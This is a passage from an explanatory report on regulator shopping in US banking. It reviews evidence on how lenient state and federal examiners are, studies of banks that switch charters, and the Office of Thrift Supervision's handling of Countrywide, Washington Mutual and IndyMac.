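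Another possibility is that the two act as good cop and bad cop, with bankers confiding in the state examiner because they fear the federal one. The researchers tested this using the change from joint to alternating oversight in the 1990s. State-chartered banks had both kinds of supervisor before and after the change, so any benefit from pairing them should have stayed about the same, but the stricter examiner now came half as often. Compared with similar national banks and thrifts, whose supervision had hardly changed, the state-chartered banks' scores improved by 0.081 points over the next two years, and they reported fewer bad loans. The test assumes that the stricter examiner's view had prevailed when both were present. If so, alternation saved paperwork but also made supervision more lenient.

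Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, supply some of the missing causal evidence. They used differences in how strictly troubled banks were supervised during the financial crisis that did not depend on the banks' condition. Tomy (2026), in a discussion of the paper, explains that these differences came from the rotation between state and federal examiners. Which examiner a bank had when trouble came was close to chance, and banks that had the stricter one faced closer scrutiny for the rest of the crisis. Stricter supervision made banks recognise more losses and pay out less in dividends. It also made regulators more likely to close banks, and to do so sooner, and it reduced the FDIC's costs when banks failed.

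Strictness raised the number of closures among troubled banks, although Agarwal and colleagues had associated leniency with more failures. Both findings can hold, because a lenient examiner may let more banks get into trouble and then wait longer to close them, while a strict one closes a bad bank before it loses more money. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of the harm leniency does, and the cost of the failures is a better one. Correia and colleagues also found that strictness could reduce lending, which the earlier study had not detected among healthier banks. As Tomy notes, their results cannot establish how strict examiners should be, because they show benefits and drawbacks without settling how to weigh them against each other.

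Amit Seru, who co-wrote the rotation study, draws a broader lesson from it in *Fixing the Fracture*, a March 2025 policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR. He argues that overlapping supervision contributed to the slow response to trouble at Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic Bank, which failed in 2023, and he recommends clearer responsibilities and a scorecard for regulators. The rotation study gives his diagnosis little direct support, though it may be right. The member banks in the study had assets below $10 billion, while Silicon Valley Bank, also a member, had about $200 billion. The brief presents no new comparison of state and federal scores for banks of that size.

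### Why state examiners are more lenient

The researchers tested three explanations by checking where the gap was wider, and concern for the local economy fitted best. State officials may hesitate to crack down on a bank when closing it would mean fewer local jobs and loans, while federal officials worry more about the banking system as a whole. The gap widened by about half when a state's unemployment rate rose by one standard deviation, and by about a fifth when house-price growth fell by one standard deviation.

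Limited resources also seem to matter, though less. The gap was narrower in states with more experienced examiners, and there was weaker evidence that spending more on training narrowed it too. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the department's budget relative to the assets it supervised made any difference.

The third explanation was that banks had captured their regulators. If examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job later (the "revolving door"), leniency should be greatest where many examiners go on to work in finance. The researchers collected state examiners' online CVs and found the opposite, with a wider gap between state and federal examiners where fewer had moved to finance. They take this as a sign that less able examiners are more lenient, since finance firms are less keen to hire them. But they use the share of examiners who move to finance both to measure skill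 and to test for the revolving door, so a larger effect of skill could hide a modest effect of job-seeking. Still, the results do not support the revolving door as the main cause.

Corruption convictions of public officials and rankings of state integrity did not explain the gap either. High state and local spending per head, which some economists treat as a sign of poor government, was associated with a wider gap, and the effect was about as large as that of unemployment. The researchers thought this result was too indirect to count as evidence of capture.

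For regulator shopping the most interesting possibility is that state departments go easy on banks to keep their fees. The gap was about a third wider for a bank one standard deviation larger than average, and larger banks pay more. In the 2012 version Agarwal and colleagues treated this as suggestive evidence of capture, and their abstract named "regulatory capture" as a partial explanation for the differences between states. The revision gives other readings equal weight. A large bank also employs more people, lends more locally and is harder to understand, so each of the three explanations predicts the same result. The researchers had no data on the fees that individual banks paid. Even before the revision, Seru had conceded that the evidence on fees was not conclusive, in an interview for Rehm's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

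In the paper's 2012 version, states with more experienced examiners looked more lenient, which the researchers thought might reflect closeness to the banks. In the 2013 version, such states looked stricter. The later analysis uses more data and more measures, but the reversal suggests that the findings about what causes the gap between state and federal examiners are much less secure than the finding that the gap exists.

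### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state agencies, sent the researchers a seven-page letter in March 2012 (CSBS 2012). It complained that nobody had consulted the states and that the paper opened with Washington Mutual, a federally chartered thrift that no state supervised. It called the charge of capture "insulting" and unsupported. It also found the focus on small banks odd after a crisis in which the largest federally supervised banks had needed rescuing.

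Its main technical objection was that state and federal examiners work together. They share findings, often attend the same meetings and usually agree on the rating in a joint examination, whichever agency leads. Esther George, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, likewise told Rehm that the difference was largely whose letterhead was on the report. If so, the study may misdescribe how examiners arrive at a score. But such cooperation should bring the two sets of scores closer than if the examiners worked alone, and it seems unlikely to produce a steady gap in one direction.

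California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf, objected that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between examinations. That is true, and CSBS was right that a downgrade does not prove the previous score wrong. But neither point explains why banks would keep looking worse when the federal examiner arrives, and Seru gave Rehm much the same answer. Haraf also suspected bias because two of the four authors worked at Federal Reserve banks. The scores are confidential, so the study needed somebody with inside access. CSBS said it could not challenge the statistical method because it lacked that access. This makes the results hard to check independently, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

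The 2013 version addressed several of the complaints. It thanked CSBS for its feedback, dropped capture as an explanation, and said that scores "rarely" change between examinations, where the earlier version had said they never do. CSBS had also objected to the assumption that the harsher score must be the right one. Possibly in response, the new version added most of the paper's evidence on the costs of leniency and conceded that the best number of problem banks is probably above zero. It still mentioned Washington Mutual in the opening paragraph.

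### What a bank could gain by choosing

The banks in the rotation did not choose their examiners, so the study cannot show that any bank shopped for a regulator. But under the same rules, the same bank would have scored better on average with only state examiners than with only federal ones.

Banks' real choices are more limited, because a state charter brings the softer examiner only every other exam, and only while the bank keeps a rating of 1 or 2. Strictness also depends on the individual examiner. In *Weighted Noise*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) found that tougher examiners led banks to raise capital and cut lending for years. They also found that examiners' discretionary ratings predicted a bank's later decline better than a simple model using only hard data, so some of the variation between examiners is informative. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi,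 Chae and colleagues (2026) put the predictable part of the ratings at 70 to 80 percent for bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, between 2005 and 2023. The remaining 20 to 30 percent includes examiners' judgment and private knowledge as well as error, as Tomy points out, so it overstates what a bank could gain from a friendlier examiner.

Agarwal and colleagues found one hint that banks respond to the gap, which was wider in states where more banks had newly taken a state charter or moved in. Lenient examiners may have attracted those banks, or examiners in growing states may have been overstretched. The rotation provides even less evidence about national banks considering leaving the OCC, because the OCC takes no part in it. The study also estimates how strict the OCC is compared with the states, but too imprecisely to help such a bank.

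## Do banks that change regulator get easier treatment?

Banks that choose their regulator are harder to study than the banks in the rotation, which had no say in who examined them. A bank that changes regulator may be expecting trouble or planning to grow, and either could affect its rating no matter who examines it. The new regulator should also turn away weak applicants, so the banks it accepts ought to be sounder than average. The main studies handle these problems differently and seem to reach conflicting conclusions.

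### Which banks leave

*Charter Flips by National Banks* (Whalen, 2002) covers 2,298 national banks from 1994 to 2001, 110 of which left for state charters. Whalen worked at the OCC, the agency those banks left, and could use its confidential bank ratings. The estimates imply that, other things equal, a bank rated 2 had about three times the odds of leaving in a given quarter as a bank rated 1, and a bank rated 3 had about twice the odds. A bank rated 4 was less likely to leave than a bank rated 1, probably because few regulators would take it. A formal enforcement action roughly tripled the odds of leaving, and a management score of 3 or worse nearly tripled them.

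This looks like regulator shopping, but Whalen notes that the OCC may have pushed its riskier banks to leave, or that managers may have blamed their supervisor for their own poor results. Banks with more loans 30 to 89 days late were less likely to leave, although banks with other signs of risk, such as heavy lending to insiders, were more likely to. A prospective regulator can easily measure late loans, so a bank with less visible risks may have had a better chance of being accepted. Whalen also suggests that managers with bad loans may have put off thinking about their charter. The study follows each bank only until it leaves, so it cannot show whether the new regulator was gentler.

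### What happens to the rating

Rezende studied what happened after banks changed regulator, using about 86,000 on-site examinations from 1993 to 2012, all at banks with assets between $20 million and $500 million. He counted only moves between national and state charters, because these replace all of a bank's supervisors at once. Such moves are rare, so only 288 of the examinations took place within a year of a move from a national to a state charter, and 98 within a year of a move the other way.

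| | Banks that began with a national charter | Banks that began with a state charter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of banks rated 3 that got an upgrade at the next examination, if they stayed | About a third | About a third |
| The same share, if they switched | About two thirds | About half |
| Risk of a rating of 3 or worse, if they stayed | 12% | 13% |
| The same risk, if they switched (simple estimate) | 5% | 4% |
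| The same risk, if they switched (estimate using fees) | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The simple estimates control for a bank's previous rating, size, recent mergers, financial ratios and state, and for the year. A second simple method gives smaller effects, of 5 and 4 percentage points.

The upgrade shares are striking but rest on very few banks. Only three of the 98 examinations that followed a move to a national charter ended in a rating of 3 or worse. If half of the banks that arrived with a 3 did not improve, at most about six banks arrived with that rating, assuming both figures come from the same examinations. The upgrade share for banks that moved to a state charter is better supported, but by the same reasoning it covers at most about 54 banks.

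When Rezende used the whole scale from 1 to 5, switching helped only the banks that moved to a state charter, whose ratings improved by 0.14 points on average. Banks that moved to a national charter did 0.08 points worse than those that stayed, a difference that was statistically significant under one of his two methods. Many of them went from a 1 under their state charter to a 2 from the OCC. The agencies treat both scores as sound, so these banks lost little, but the OCC was evidently not generous to all newcomers.

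### Fees as a test of cause

To test whether switching itself improves ratings, Rezende needed switches that had nothing to do with a bank's condition, so he looked at the agencies' fees. If ratings also improve at banks that switch only because the other charter is cheaper, the switch is the likely cause. Economists call a factor like fees an instrument, and it must influence whether banks switch without affecting their ratings in any other way.

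A bank's actual fee doesn't meet that condition, because the OCC adds a surcharge for weak banks. Rezende therefore calculated what each bank would pay under each charter if fees depended only on size. Size can affect ratings too, so he allowed for a smooth relationship between size and ratings and relied on the bends and jumps in the fee schedules. In 2012, for example, New York charged a bank with just under $50 million in assets about $13,000 a year and one just above that size about $37,000. There is no reason to expect banks' health to change suddenly at that size.

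National banks were more likely to leave the OCC when its fee rose relative to the state's. An increase of one standard deviation raised the predicted share leaving each year from 1.6 to 2.2 percent. When Rezende added fees to the model, the estimated risk of a poor rating after a switch fell almost to zero in both directions. Taken literally, this means a bank could almost guarantee itself a rating of 1 or 2 by changing its charter.

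The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. The OCC's fees had no detectable influence on whether state banks switched. Yet when Rezende used those fees as his only instrument for state banks, he got the same estimate as with his other instruments, a fall of 14 percentage points. An instrument that does not predict switching cannot be used to measure the effect of switching, so the estimate must come mainly from something else. Rezende attributes the larger effect mostly to the model's mathematical form, which assumes that the unmeasured influences on switching and on ratings jointly follow a normal distribution. He argues that fees still make the estimates more precise. In one version of the model, however, the estimated correlation between the unmeasured influences is 1, the highest possible value, which often means that the data are insufficient to estimate it reliably.

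Rezende had the OCC's fee schedule for each year, but he collected the states' schedules in 2013 and applied them to examinations as far back as 1993, though he acknowledges that some had changed. This is a bigger problem for the result on state banks, whose moves depended only on the states' fees, than for the result on national banks, which is the same when he uses the OCC's fees alone. Fees could also affect ratings directly, because they pay for supervision. For example, a department that charges larger banks more might send them more experienced examiners. The model removes constant differences between states, but not differences like this within a state.

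The simple estimates, a fall of 4 to 9 percentage points depending on the method and direction, are more reliable. They could still be too large if regulators admitted banks that were sounder than their accounts suggested, or too small if banks tended to switch when they could see a downgrade coming.

### Three ways to a better rating

A bank's rating can improve after a switch without any regulator lowering its standard. Two honest agencies will sometimes disagree about a bank, which can then move to the one that rates it more favorably. This would explain why the risk of a poor rating falls whether banks join the OCC or leave it for a state regulator. If state examiners were simply more lenient than the OCC's, banks that joined the OCC should have been more likely to receive a rating of 3.

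Colonial Bank seems to have hoped for easier treatment from a new regulator. It changed regulators three times in eleven years, and the OCC believed that its own examiners' findings had prompted the last switch, in 2008. That switch gained the bank little time, because the FDIC and Alabama's banking department cut its rating to 3 only three months after the switch.

A regulator may instead be generous to newcomers, either to attract more of them or because it knows less about them. Vineyard Bank moved from a state charter to the OCC in 2006, after the OCC had examined it and given it a rating of 2. An OCC official later told Treasury auditors that the agency had not known about steps the bank's previous regulators had taken to address its problems. The OCC gave Vineyard another 2 in 2007, and the auditors concluded that it should have judged the bank's risk controls more harshly. The OCC's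 lack of information explains the first rating better than the second, but the auditors did not report that the agency had overlooked anything on purpose.

The new regulator may also be slow to examine the bank. Silverton Bank moved from the Federal Reserve to the OCC in August 2007 and kept its rating of 2, although OCC examiners had found significant weaknesses that May. The OCC did not carry out a full examination until June 2008, when it downgraded the bank to 5. By then 17 months had passed since the last full examination, although the limit for such a bank was 12.

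All three banks failed in 2009, and the details come from official inquiries into those failures. These cases show that each explanation is possible but not which is most common, because banks that switch and prosper are not the subject of such inquiries. The explanation matters for policy because a prompt full examination would deal with delay but not with a regulator that is courting new banks. A move to a regulator that rates the bank better could be harmless if that regulator understands the bank's business better. Rezende's averages cannot separate the three explanations. Following the same banks over several examinations would help, because an advantage from delay should disappear at the first full examination, while one from a better match should last.

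### Profits and failures

Rosen examined how switching affected banks' financial results rather than their ratings. He left out switches connected with mergers, which can distort a bank's accounts for years. Between the year before a switch and the fifth year after it, return on assets rose by 0.09 percentage points, about a tenth of its usual level, relative to similar banks that never switched. Switchers' equity capital fell by 0.46 percent of assets. Switches made after 1991 raised return on assets by 0.21 percentage points, while earlier switches had no measurable effect on it.

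Rosen sees this as evidence of beneficial competition, and his earlier papers suggest how it might work. *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?* (Rosen, 2001) studied 1,522 switches between 1983 and 1999. Banks were more likely to switch when making large changes to their loan mix, and return on equity rose from 9.98 percent the year before a switch to 11.43 percent the year after. The published version, *Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen, 2003), concluded that regulators specialise in different kinds of bank and that switching lets banks escape examiners who want to minimise their work.

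Whalen was not persuaded by the argument about lazy examiners. Changes in a bank's loan mix are a poor measure of how hard it is to supervise. The OCC, which is funded by bank fees, should also be less willing than the FDIC to let its examiners drive banks away, yet the link between changing loans and changing regulators was almost the same at both agencies. The gain in profits may not be due to the switch, since a bank that was already changing its strategy might have become more profitable under its old regulator too.

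In still earlier work, on banks that changed charters from 1980 to 1993, Rosen reached nearly the opposite view. He found that they did worse than similar banks that kept their charters, according to American Banker's *Research Scan*, and he suspected their managers of trying to hide bad news by bringing in examiners who did not know the bank. Most of those years fall within the period for which his 2005 paper finds no gain, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to, though finding that banks did worse is still different from finding no gain.

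Leniency could explain the higher reported profits, because a bank looks more profitable when its examiner lets it postpone losses. But this is unlikely to explain much of the gain after 1991, because return on assets in the rotation study differed by only 0.017 points between federal and state turns, less than a tenth of the increase Rosen found.

The two economists seem to disagree most sharply about failures. Rosen concludes that switching does not make banks more likely to fail, whereas Rezende finds that recent switchers fail more often than other banks with the same rating. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012, and among banks rated 2, about one and a half times as likely. In a broader analysis of 10,352 banks that also controls for their financial accounts, switching in the past four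 years was associated with a rise in the annual failure rate from 0.27 to 0.74 percent. This estimate is rough because only 289 of the banks failed or needed assistance.

Rezende uses these failures to test whether switchers' ratings were too good, not to argue that switching caused the failures. If a switcher rated 2 is riskier than other banks rated 2, its rating was probably too good. But all three explanations for better ratings predict this pattern, as does a fourth, that switchers tend to take risks that CAMELS ratings do not capture under any regulator.

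In Rosen's own data, too, banks that switched after 1991 had about twice the odds of failing within five years as other banks with the same profits, capital and loans. He discounts this because switchers' profits had risen, so they were being compared with unusually profitable banks. When he instead compares them with banks that matched them at the time of the switch, 0.30 percent of switchers would have been expected to fail within five years, and only 0.17 percent did. But 0.17 percent of the banks that switched between 1992 and 2001 is one or two banks, too few to show that switching was safe. Rosen's data on failures also end in 2004, before the financial crisis.

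### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Period and sample | What it measures | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen's early work | Charter changes, 1980–1993 | Financial performance | Switchers did worse |
| Rosen (2005) | Changes of federal regulator, 1977–2003, without mergers | Profits and failures | Profits rose after 1991; no clear rise in failures |
| Whalen | 2,298 national banks, 1994–2001 | Who leaves | Weaker ratings made leaving more likely, except for the worst banks |
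| Rezende | Examinations of small banks, 1993–2012 | Ratings and failures | Fewer poor ratings; more failures at a given rating |

These findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. A bank can receive a more lenient rating, earn higher profits and still survive while the economy does well. Rosen's late period was calm, and few banks of any kind failed, whereas Rezende's data include the crisis, when an overly generous rating was more likely to be followed by failure.

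The studies also mix banks with different motives. In Rezende's sample, 35 percent of the banks that moved to a national charter belonged to a holding company that had recently merged, compared with 9 percent of the state banks that stayed. Many such groups are probably trying to deal with fewer regulators. Whalen notes that 88 percent of state banks' moves between the FDIC and the Federal Reserve from 1990 to 2001 were to the Federal Reserve, which already supervises every holding company. Rosen's main sample includes moves like these, though he got similar results for charter changes alone. Other banks moved to save on fees. The more banks with these other motives a sample contains, the harder it is to detect what happens to those that wanted a gentler examiner.

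At most, the evidence supports the conclusions that switching probably lowers a small bank's risk of a 3 rating by several percentage points and that recent switchers are somewhat riskier than their ratings suggest. It does not show that regulators relax their standards to attract banks. It also cannot show whether regulators go easier on the banks they already have in order to keep them. Rezende thinks this is likely, but comparing switchers with stayers would not detect it.

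### Where banks are moving now

In the decade after the crisis, far more banks gave up national charters than adopted them, but that may be changing. *Converting to a National Bank Charter* (2026), a memo to clients from the law firm Cravath, reports a recent increase in state banks seeking national charters and attributes it partly to changes in regulation. It lists uniform supervision and exemption from some state laws among the benefits. But an adviser interviewed for Bank Director's *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?* knew of as many banks considering a move to a national charter as away from one.

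Some of the interest comes from firms that deal in digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. They filed a dozen applications for new national charters or conversions between early January and mid-June 2026, according to OCC figures in Bank Director's *Applicants Race to Secure National Bank Charters*. United Texas Bank won approval to convert from a state to a national charter, and plans to hold digital assets for customers and provide infrastructure for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value (Bankers Digest's *United Texas Bank Nurtures a Digital Future With Conversion to National Charter*). The OCC is encouraging applicants. It announced that it was "once again open for business" and had received 40 applications for new charters in 18 months, compared with fewer than four a year from 2011 to 2014 (OCC, 2026). Those 40 applications don't include banks switching from another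 regulator.

Citizens Business Bank, a California bank with about $20 billion in assets, switched from a state charter to the OCC's federal charter in December 2025. Its chief executive, David Brager, said the bank wanted to deal with one regulator instead of two and that the difference in fees was "not material at all", according to American Banker's *Why some California-licensed banks may seek federal charters*. Only three California banks have made this switch since 2019, but Brager said other bankers had been calling to ask how it went.

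Fees are part of the reason some California banks are interested in switching from the state regulator to the OCC, a federal one. California's banking department raised its fees after Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, the two largest banks it supervised, failed in 2023, while the OCC has cut its own. Tim Coffey, an analyst at Brean Capital, estimated that switching would lower fees by more than 10 percent for several of the state's smallest banks but raise them by 70 percent for East West, one of the largest. Bankers also expect tougher state oversight. California chose Rohit Chopra, a former head of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau whom many bankers disliked, to run a new agency above the banking department from July 2026. Coffey called the appointment "the last straw" for some banks, though he knew of none that had yet applied to leave.

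If these banks leave, they will be leaving state examiners, whom the rotation study found to be the more lenient on safety and soundness. They complain mainly about cost and consumer protection, which a CAMELS rating hardly reflects. Departures may also encourage more departures, because the department would have to cut its spending or charge the remaining banks more. Whalen found that national banks in the 1990s were also more likely to leave in states where others had recently left, but attributed this to the advantages of those states' charters.

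## What did the Office of Thrift Supervision do to attract and keep lenders?

After several of the biggest thrifts supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) collapsed, investigators published the agency's internal emails. These help show how officials behave while a large client is deciding whether to join them or stay, which averages over thousands of banks cannot show. The record includes one clear case of a lender changing regulators, Countrywide, and the agency's long relationship with Washington Mutual, a thrift that never left.

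### A charter to promote

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised. Its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2007* (2007) reported 831 of them, compared with about 12,000 savings institutions in the 1920s. Their assets had grown by more than 55 percent in five years, though, and a few very large thrifts held much of the total. Seventy thrifts in the western region held $607 billion of the industry's $1.57 trillion, and Washington Mutual alone had about $300 billion.

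John Reich, who became director in 2005, wrote in the same report that one of his major goals was to highlight the strengths of the thrift charter. His staff took a new information booth to banking conferences and talked to executives about the charter's value. The agency said it aimed to keep thrifts safe "with a minimum of burden on the industry". Managers in its southeastern region made a "customer service call" to each thrift every six months. Applications for new institutions rose from 19 to 51 in a year.

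Much of what the OTS offered lenders came from federal law and did not depend on lenient examiners. A federal thrift could open branches in any state, was exempt from state laws on lending and deposits, and could put its whole corporate group under one federal regulator. The banking group Wachovia, which had recently bought a large thrift, was using the charter for mortgage lending nationwide partly because of these benefits. The OTS's staff had also grown by nearly 14 percent under Reich, which suggests that the agency did not compete only through lax supervision.

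The OTS's leaders were openly deregulatory. ProPublica, summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reported that the agency called banks "customers" and wanted to spare them "regulatory intrusion". A 2003 photograph shows James Gilleran, who then ran the OTS, holding a chainsaw alongside banking industry representatives. A leader of the FDIC posed with them, so the attitude was not confined to agencies funded by supervisory fees.

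### Countrywide changes regulator

Countrywide Financial, the country's largest mortgage lender, announced in November 2006 that it would give up its national bank charter and move to OTS supervision. At the time, the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company and the OCC supervised its bank. Countrywide said it had decided after "several months of strategic analysis" that a single regulator would suit it better, National Mortgage News reported. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) reported that $88.9 billion in assets would move and that some people considered the OTS more tolerant.

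The OTS approved the conversion of Countrywide's bank to a thrift on March 5, 2007, according to the OCC's index of OTS orders. The bank began operating as a thrift a week later and immediately became one of the three largest under the agency's supervision. The OTS listed the conversion among the major developments in its western region.

Press reports at the time described two advantages of OTS supervision for Countrywide. The Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006) reported that national banks faced stricter capital guidelines. HousingWire reported that under its old regulators Countrywide had to record a loss as soon as it eased the terms of a struggling borrower's loan. Under the OTS, it could avoid this if it persuaded the agency that the collateral was still strong. This difference mattered because Countrywide eased the terms of about 2,000 loans that June,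 roughly double the monthly figure a year earlier.

Public records show that the OTS approved Countrywide's switch, but it is harder to establish whether the agency also promised leniency, because that claim rests on the Post's reporting. In November 2008 the Post reported that Countrywide had switched because it felt pressured by its existing regulators, and that the OTS had promised it "more flexible oversight" of its mortgage lending. The story also ran elsewhere as *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008). Scott Polakoff, the agency's senior deputy director, said that Countrywide had been warned not to expect easier treatment.

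The timing of Countrywide's move to the OTS suggests that new mortgage standards may have played a part. In October 2006 the federal regulators jointly issued guidance tightening standards for "nontraditional" mortgages, such as those that let borrowers put off repaying what they owe. In *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, delivered at a Senate hearing on the crisis, Levin (2010) said that the other agencies told lenders to comply promptly, while the OTS gave its thrifts more time. Countrywide announced its move a month after the guidance appeared. It had been considering the move for months, so it cannot have been reacting to the final text, but it may well have expected the new standards.

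The mortgage market collapsed about four months after the switch, and Countrywide nearly collapsed with it. Bank of America agreed to buy the company in January 2008, and in March 2009 the OTS approved the return of Countrywide's bank to a national charter so that it could merge with Bank of America. Countrywide must therefore have made most of its bad loans before the OTS was responsible for it. The case is good evidence that a lender chose its regulator and that the regulator welcomed it, but the OTS had little time to do much harm.

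### Washington Mutual, the largest payer

Washington Mutual was already a thrift, so the OTS only had to keep it. The bank supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's fee income from 2003 to 2008, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). At the 2008 level of fees, that is $32 million to $40 million a year.

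In 2005 the thrift began shifting from fixed-rate mortgages to riskier loans. Its managers estimated that it made 1.5 percent on the sale of a subprime loan and 0.19 percent on a fixed-rate one. Its main product, the option adjustable-rate mortgage, let borrowers pay less than the interest due each month and added the shortfall to their debt. Borrowers stated their income without proof on almost three quarters of these loans.

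Between 2003 and 2008, OTS examiners sent the thrift 193 memoranda containing 545 findings on safety and soundness. They classed 67 as criticisms, which required correction and a written reply; 380 as recommendations, which were secondary concerns; and 96 as observations, which by definition were not regulatory concerns. The other two had no recorded class.

| Year of examination | Findings | Of which criticisms | Composite CAMELS rating |
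|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 148 | 25 | 2 |
| 2004 | 116 | 11 | 2 |
| 2005 | 64 | 11 | 2 |
| 2006 | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| 2007 | 68 | 1 | 2 |
| 2008 | 104 | 16 | 3 from February, 4 from September |

In its final report of April 2011, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported "over 500 serious operational deficiencies" from 2004 to 2008. The inspectors general counted 397 findings in those years, only 42 of them criticisms. The subcommittee's figure includes the thrift's subprime affiliate, Long Beach Mortgage, and may include kinds of finding that the inspectors general left out, but "serious" still looks too strong for many of the deficiencies.

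Criticisms fell from 25 to 1 between 2003 and 2007, while the thrift's lending became riskier. Some of the fall may reflect real progress, since examiners thought the underwriting of ordinary loans had improved by 2006. But the thrift could also bargain over how examiners classified a finding. In May 2006 one of its employees wrote in an email that a colleague had persuaded the OTS to "see the light" and change an underwriting finding into a recommendation. The email is an exhibit in the hearing record, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010).

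From 2001 to 2007 the OTS gave Washington Mutual a composite rating of 2. Examiners told the inspectors general that a worse score for asset quality would have been hard to justify while borrowers were paying and the thrift was making money. But the OTS warned examiners in its own guidance that profitable loans were not enough to excuse high credit risk. In 2005 the examiner in charge wrote to his superiors that, without losses to point to, it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging". In September 2007 the OTS improved the thrift's score for liquidity, the ability to meet withdrawals, from 2 to 1. The thrift failed a year later in a run by depositors.

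The regulator's rating also affected the price of deposit insurance, because the FDIC had to base premiums mainly on that rating and the thrift's capital. A lenient regulator could therefore keep a risky thrift's premiums too low. Washington Mutual stayed in the cheapest category until the end of 2007, although the FDIC's own analysts had begun to worry about it in 2004.

### Late enforcement

The OTS cut Washington Mutual's composite rating to 3 in February 2008, after the thrift lost $1 billion in a quarter. It then asked the thrift's board for a resolution promising improvements, which a Washington Mutual employee drafted. Two OTS officials in the western region objected that the resolution required no specific corrections, but their director, Darrel Dochow, approved it.

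In June the agency decided on a stronger but still informal step, a memorandum of understanding. Emails show that the thrift's chief executive, Kerry Killinger, pressed for delay. The OTS also agreed to drop a requirement for an outside review of the board's oversight, though its examiners had for years found that oversight weak. It signed the memorandum on September 7 and closed the thrift 18 days later. JPMorgan Chase bought the business at no cost to the insurance fund.

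The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General concluded that the OTS should have followed its own policy and taken formal action against Washington Mutual earlier. They thought it speculative to say that this would have saved the thrift. Earlier action might still have reduced the losses, because Washington Mutual made almost $618 billion of home loans between 2005 and 2007, while the OTS was repeating the same findings about the thrift's lending.

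### Keeping the insurer out

Until 2005 the FDIC was the main federal regulator of a smaller bank in the Washington Mutual group, and it worked well with the OTS. After the group merged that bank into the thrift, the FDIC needed the OTS's permission to send additional examiners. An agreement between the agencies required the FDIC to show heightened risk first, but the inspectors general pointed out that it needed access to show that risk.

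The OTS refused an FDIC request for access to Washington Mutual in 2006, then granted limited access about two months later. In 2007 it let FDIC examiners in but would not let them read the home loan files, where the main risk lay. According to Levin, the OTS's western region director told his staff that the message from above was "Absolutely no FDIC participation on any OTS 1 and 2 rated exams". A rating of 2 therefore protected Washington Mutual from a second opinion as well as from enforcement.

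In 2008 the agencies disagreed openly over Washington Mutual. The FDIC wanted the bank rated 4 and another $5 billion of capital, and the OTS resisted until September 18, a week before the bank failed. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, attributed the dispute to the agencies' different jobs. A bank's main regulator hopes to restore it to health, while the insurer wants to step in early, before the bank loses more value. That conflict would exist even if banks paid no fees to their regulators.

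### IndyMac and AIG

The OTS treated IndyMac, a California thrift, still more generously. In May 2008 Dochow let it count money its parent paid in after the end of March as capital it held in March. This let IndyMac avoid regulatory restrictions two months before it collapsed, according to The American Prospect, which quoted the Post's account of a federal inquiry. Columbia Journalism Review cited the Post's report that Dochow had done the same for other thrifts. The OTS removed him from his job that December. IndyMac's failure used up 24 percent of the deposit insurance fund.

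Backdating IndyMac's capital was a clearer breach than giving a generous rating, because it put a false figure into a public filing. But it is weaker evidence about regulator shopping, because IndyMac was close to failure and another regulator would have had good reason to turn it away. Dochow also had a history of patience with failing thrifts. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulator takes heat over IndyMac* reports that in the 1980s he was among the Washington officials who balked at closing Lincoln Savings two years before it collapsed.

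The insurer American International Group (AIG) came under the OTS because it owned a thrift. European law required large foreign financial groups to have an acceptable group-wide supervisor, and European authorities accepted the OTS for AIG. In its 2007 report, the agency called such recognition a "striking sign" of the quality of its supervision. The federal government had to rescue AIG in September 2008, after a unit that had insured other firms against losses on mortgage securities could not meet those firms' demands for cash. The OTS was built to oversee home lenders and had taken on far more than it could supervise, but these events don't show that AIG chose the OTS for leniency.

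### How good is the defence?

Thrifts had to hold most of their assets in mortgage lending, so a housing crash would have hurt them under any regulator. Polakoff argued similarly, telling the Post that banks will fail when events go far beyond "reasonable expectation or modeling", UPI reported. But the law did not require thrifts to lend without checking incomes. Riskier loans grew from about a third of Washington Mutual's home lending to three quarters. The OCC's index lists 48 thrifts that the OTS closed between January 2008 and July 2011, about 6 percent of the number it supervised in 2007. Most thrifts survived the crash under the same charter and regulator, so neither was enough to make a lender fail.

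Firms under other agencies, including Citigroup, also failed or needed rescuing. This weakens the claim that the OTS was uniquely bad, but fees may still have contributed to the problem, because the OCC also depended on them for funding. *Neglect and Inaction*, a report by the advocacy group Center for Responsible Lending, accused both agencies of treating banks as customers who might take their fees elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues found no clear difference between the OTS's ratings and those of state examiners, though their estimate was imprecise, so the ratings in general don't show that the OTS was lenient.

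The agency's best defence is that its examiners did their work. They spent about 31,000 hours on the examination that began in September 2007, up from 18,000 on the 2003 examination, and warned in 2005 that a strong market might be hiding the risk. But this is a weaker defence of their superiors. One examiner wrote that stated-income loans "never should have been allowed in the first place". When an OTS policy official called loans made without income or asset figures unsafe, the western region dismissed him as a "lone ranger". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described examiners who were demoralized because they could not stop practices they knew to be unsound.

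Two of Washington Mutual's former chief risk officers agreed that the agency was lenient. One of them, Ron Cathcart, testified that it was "much more light-handed" than other regulators he had known. He had some interest in spreading the blame, but few witnesses could compare the agency with other regulators.

### Shopping or ordinary weak supervision?

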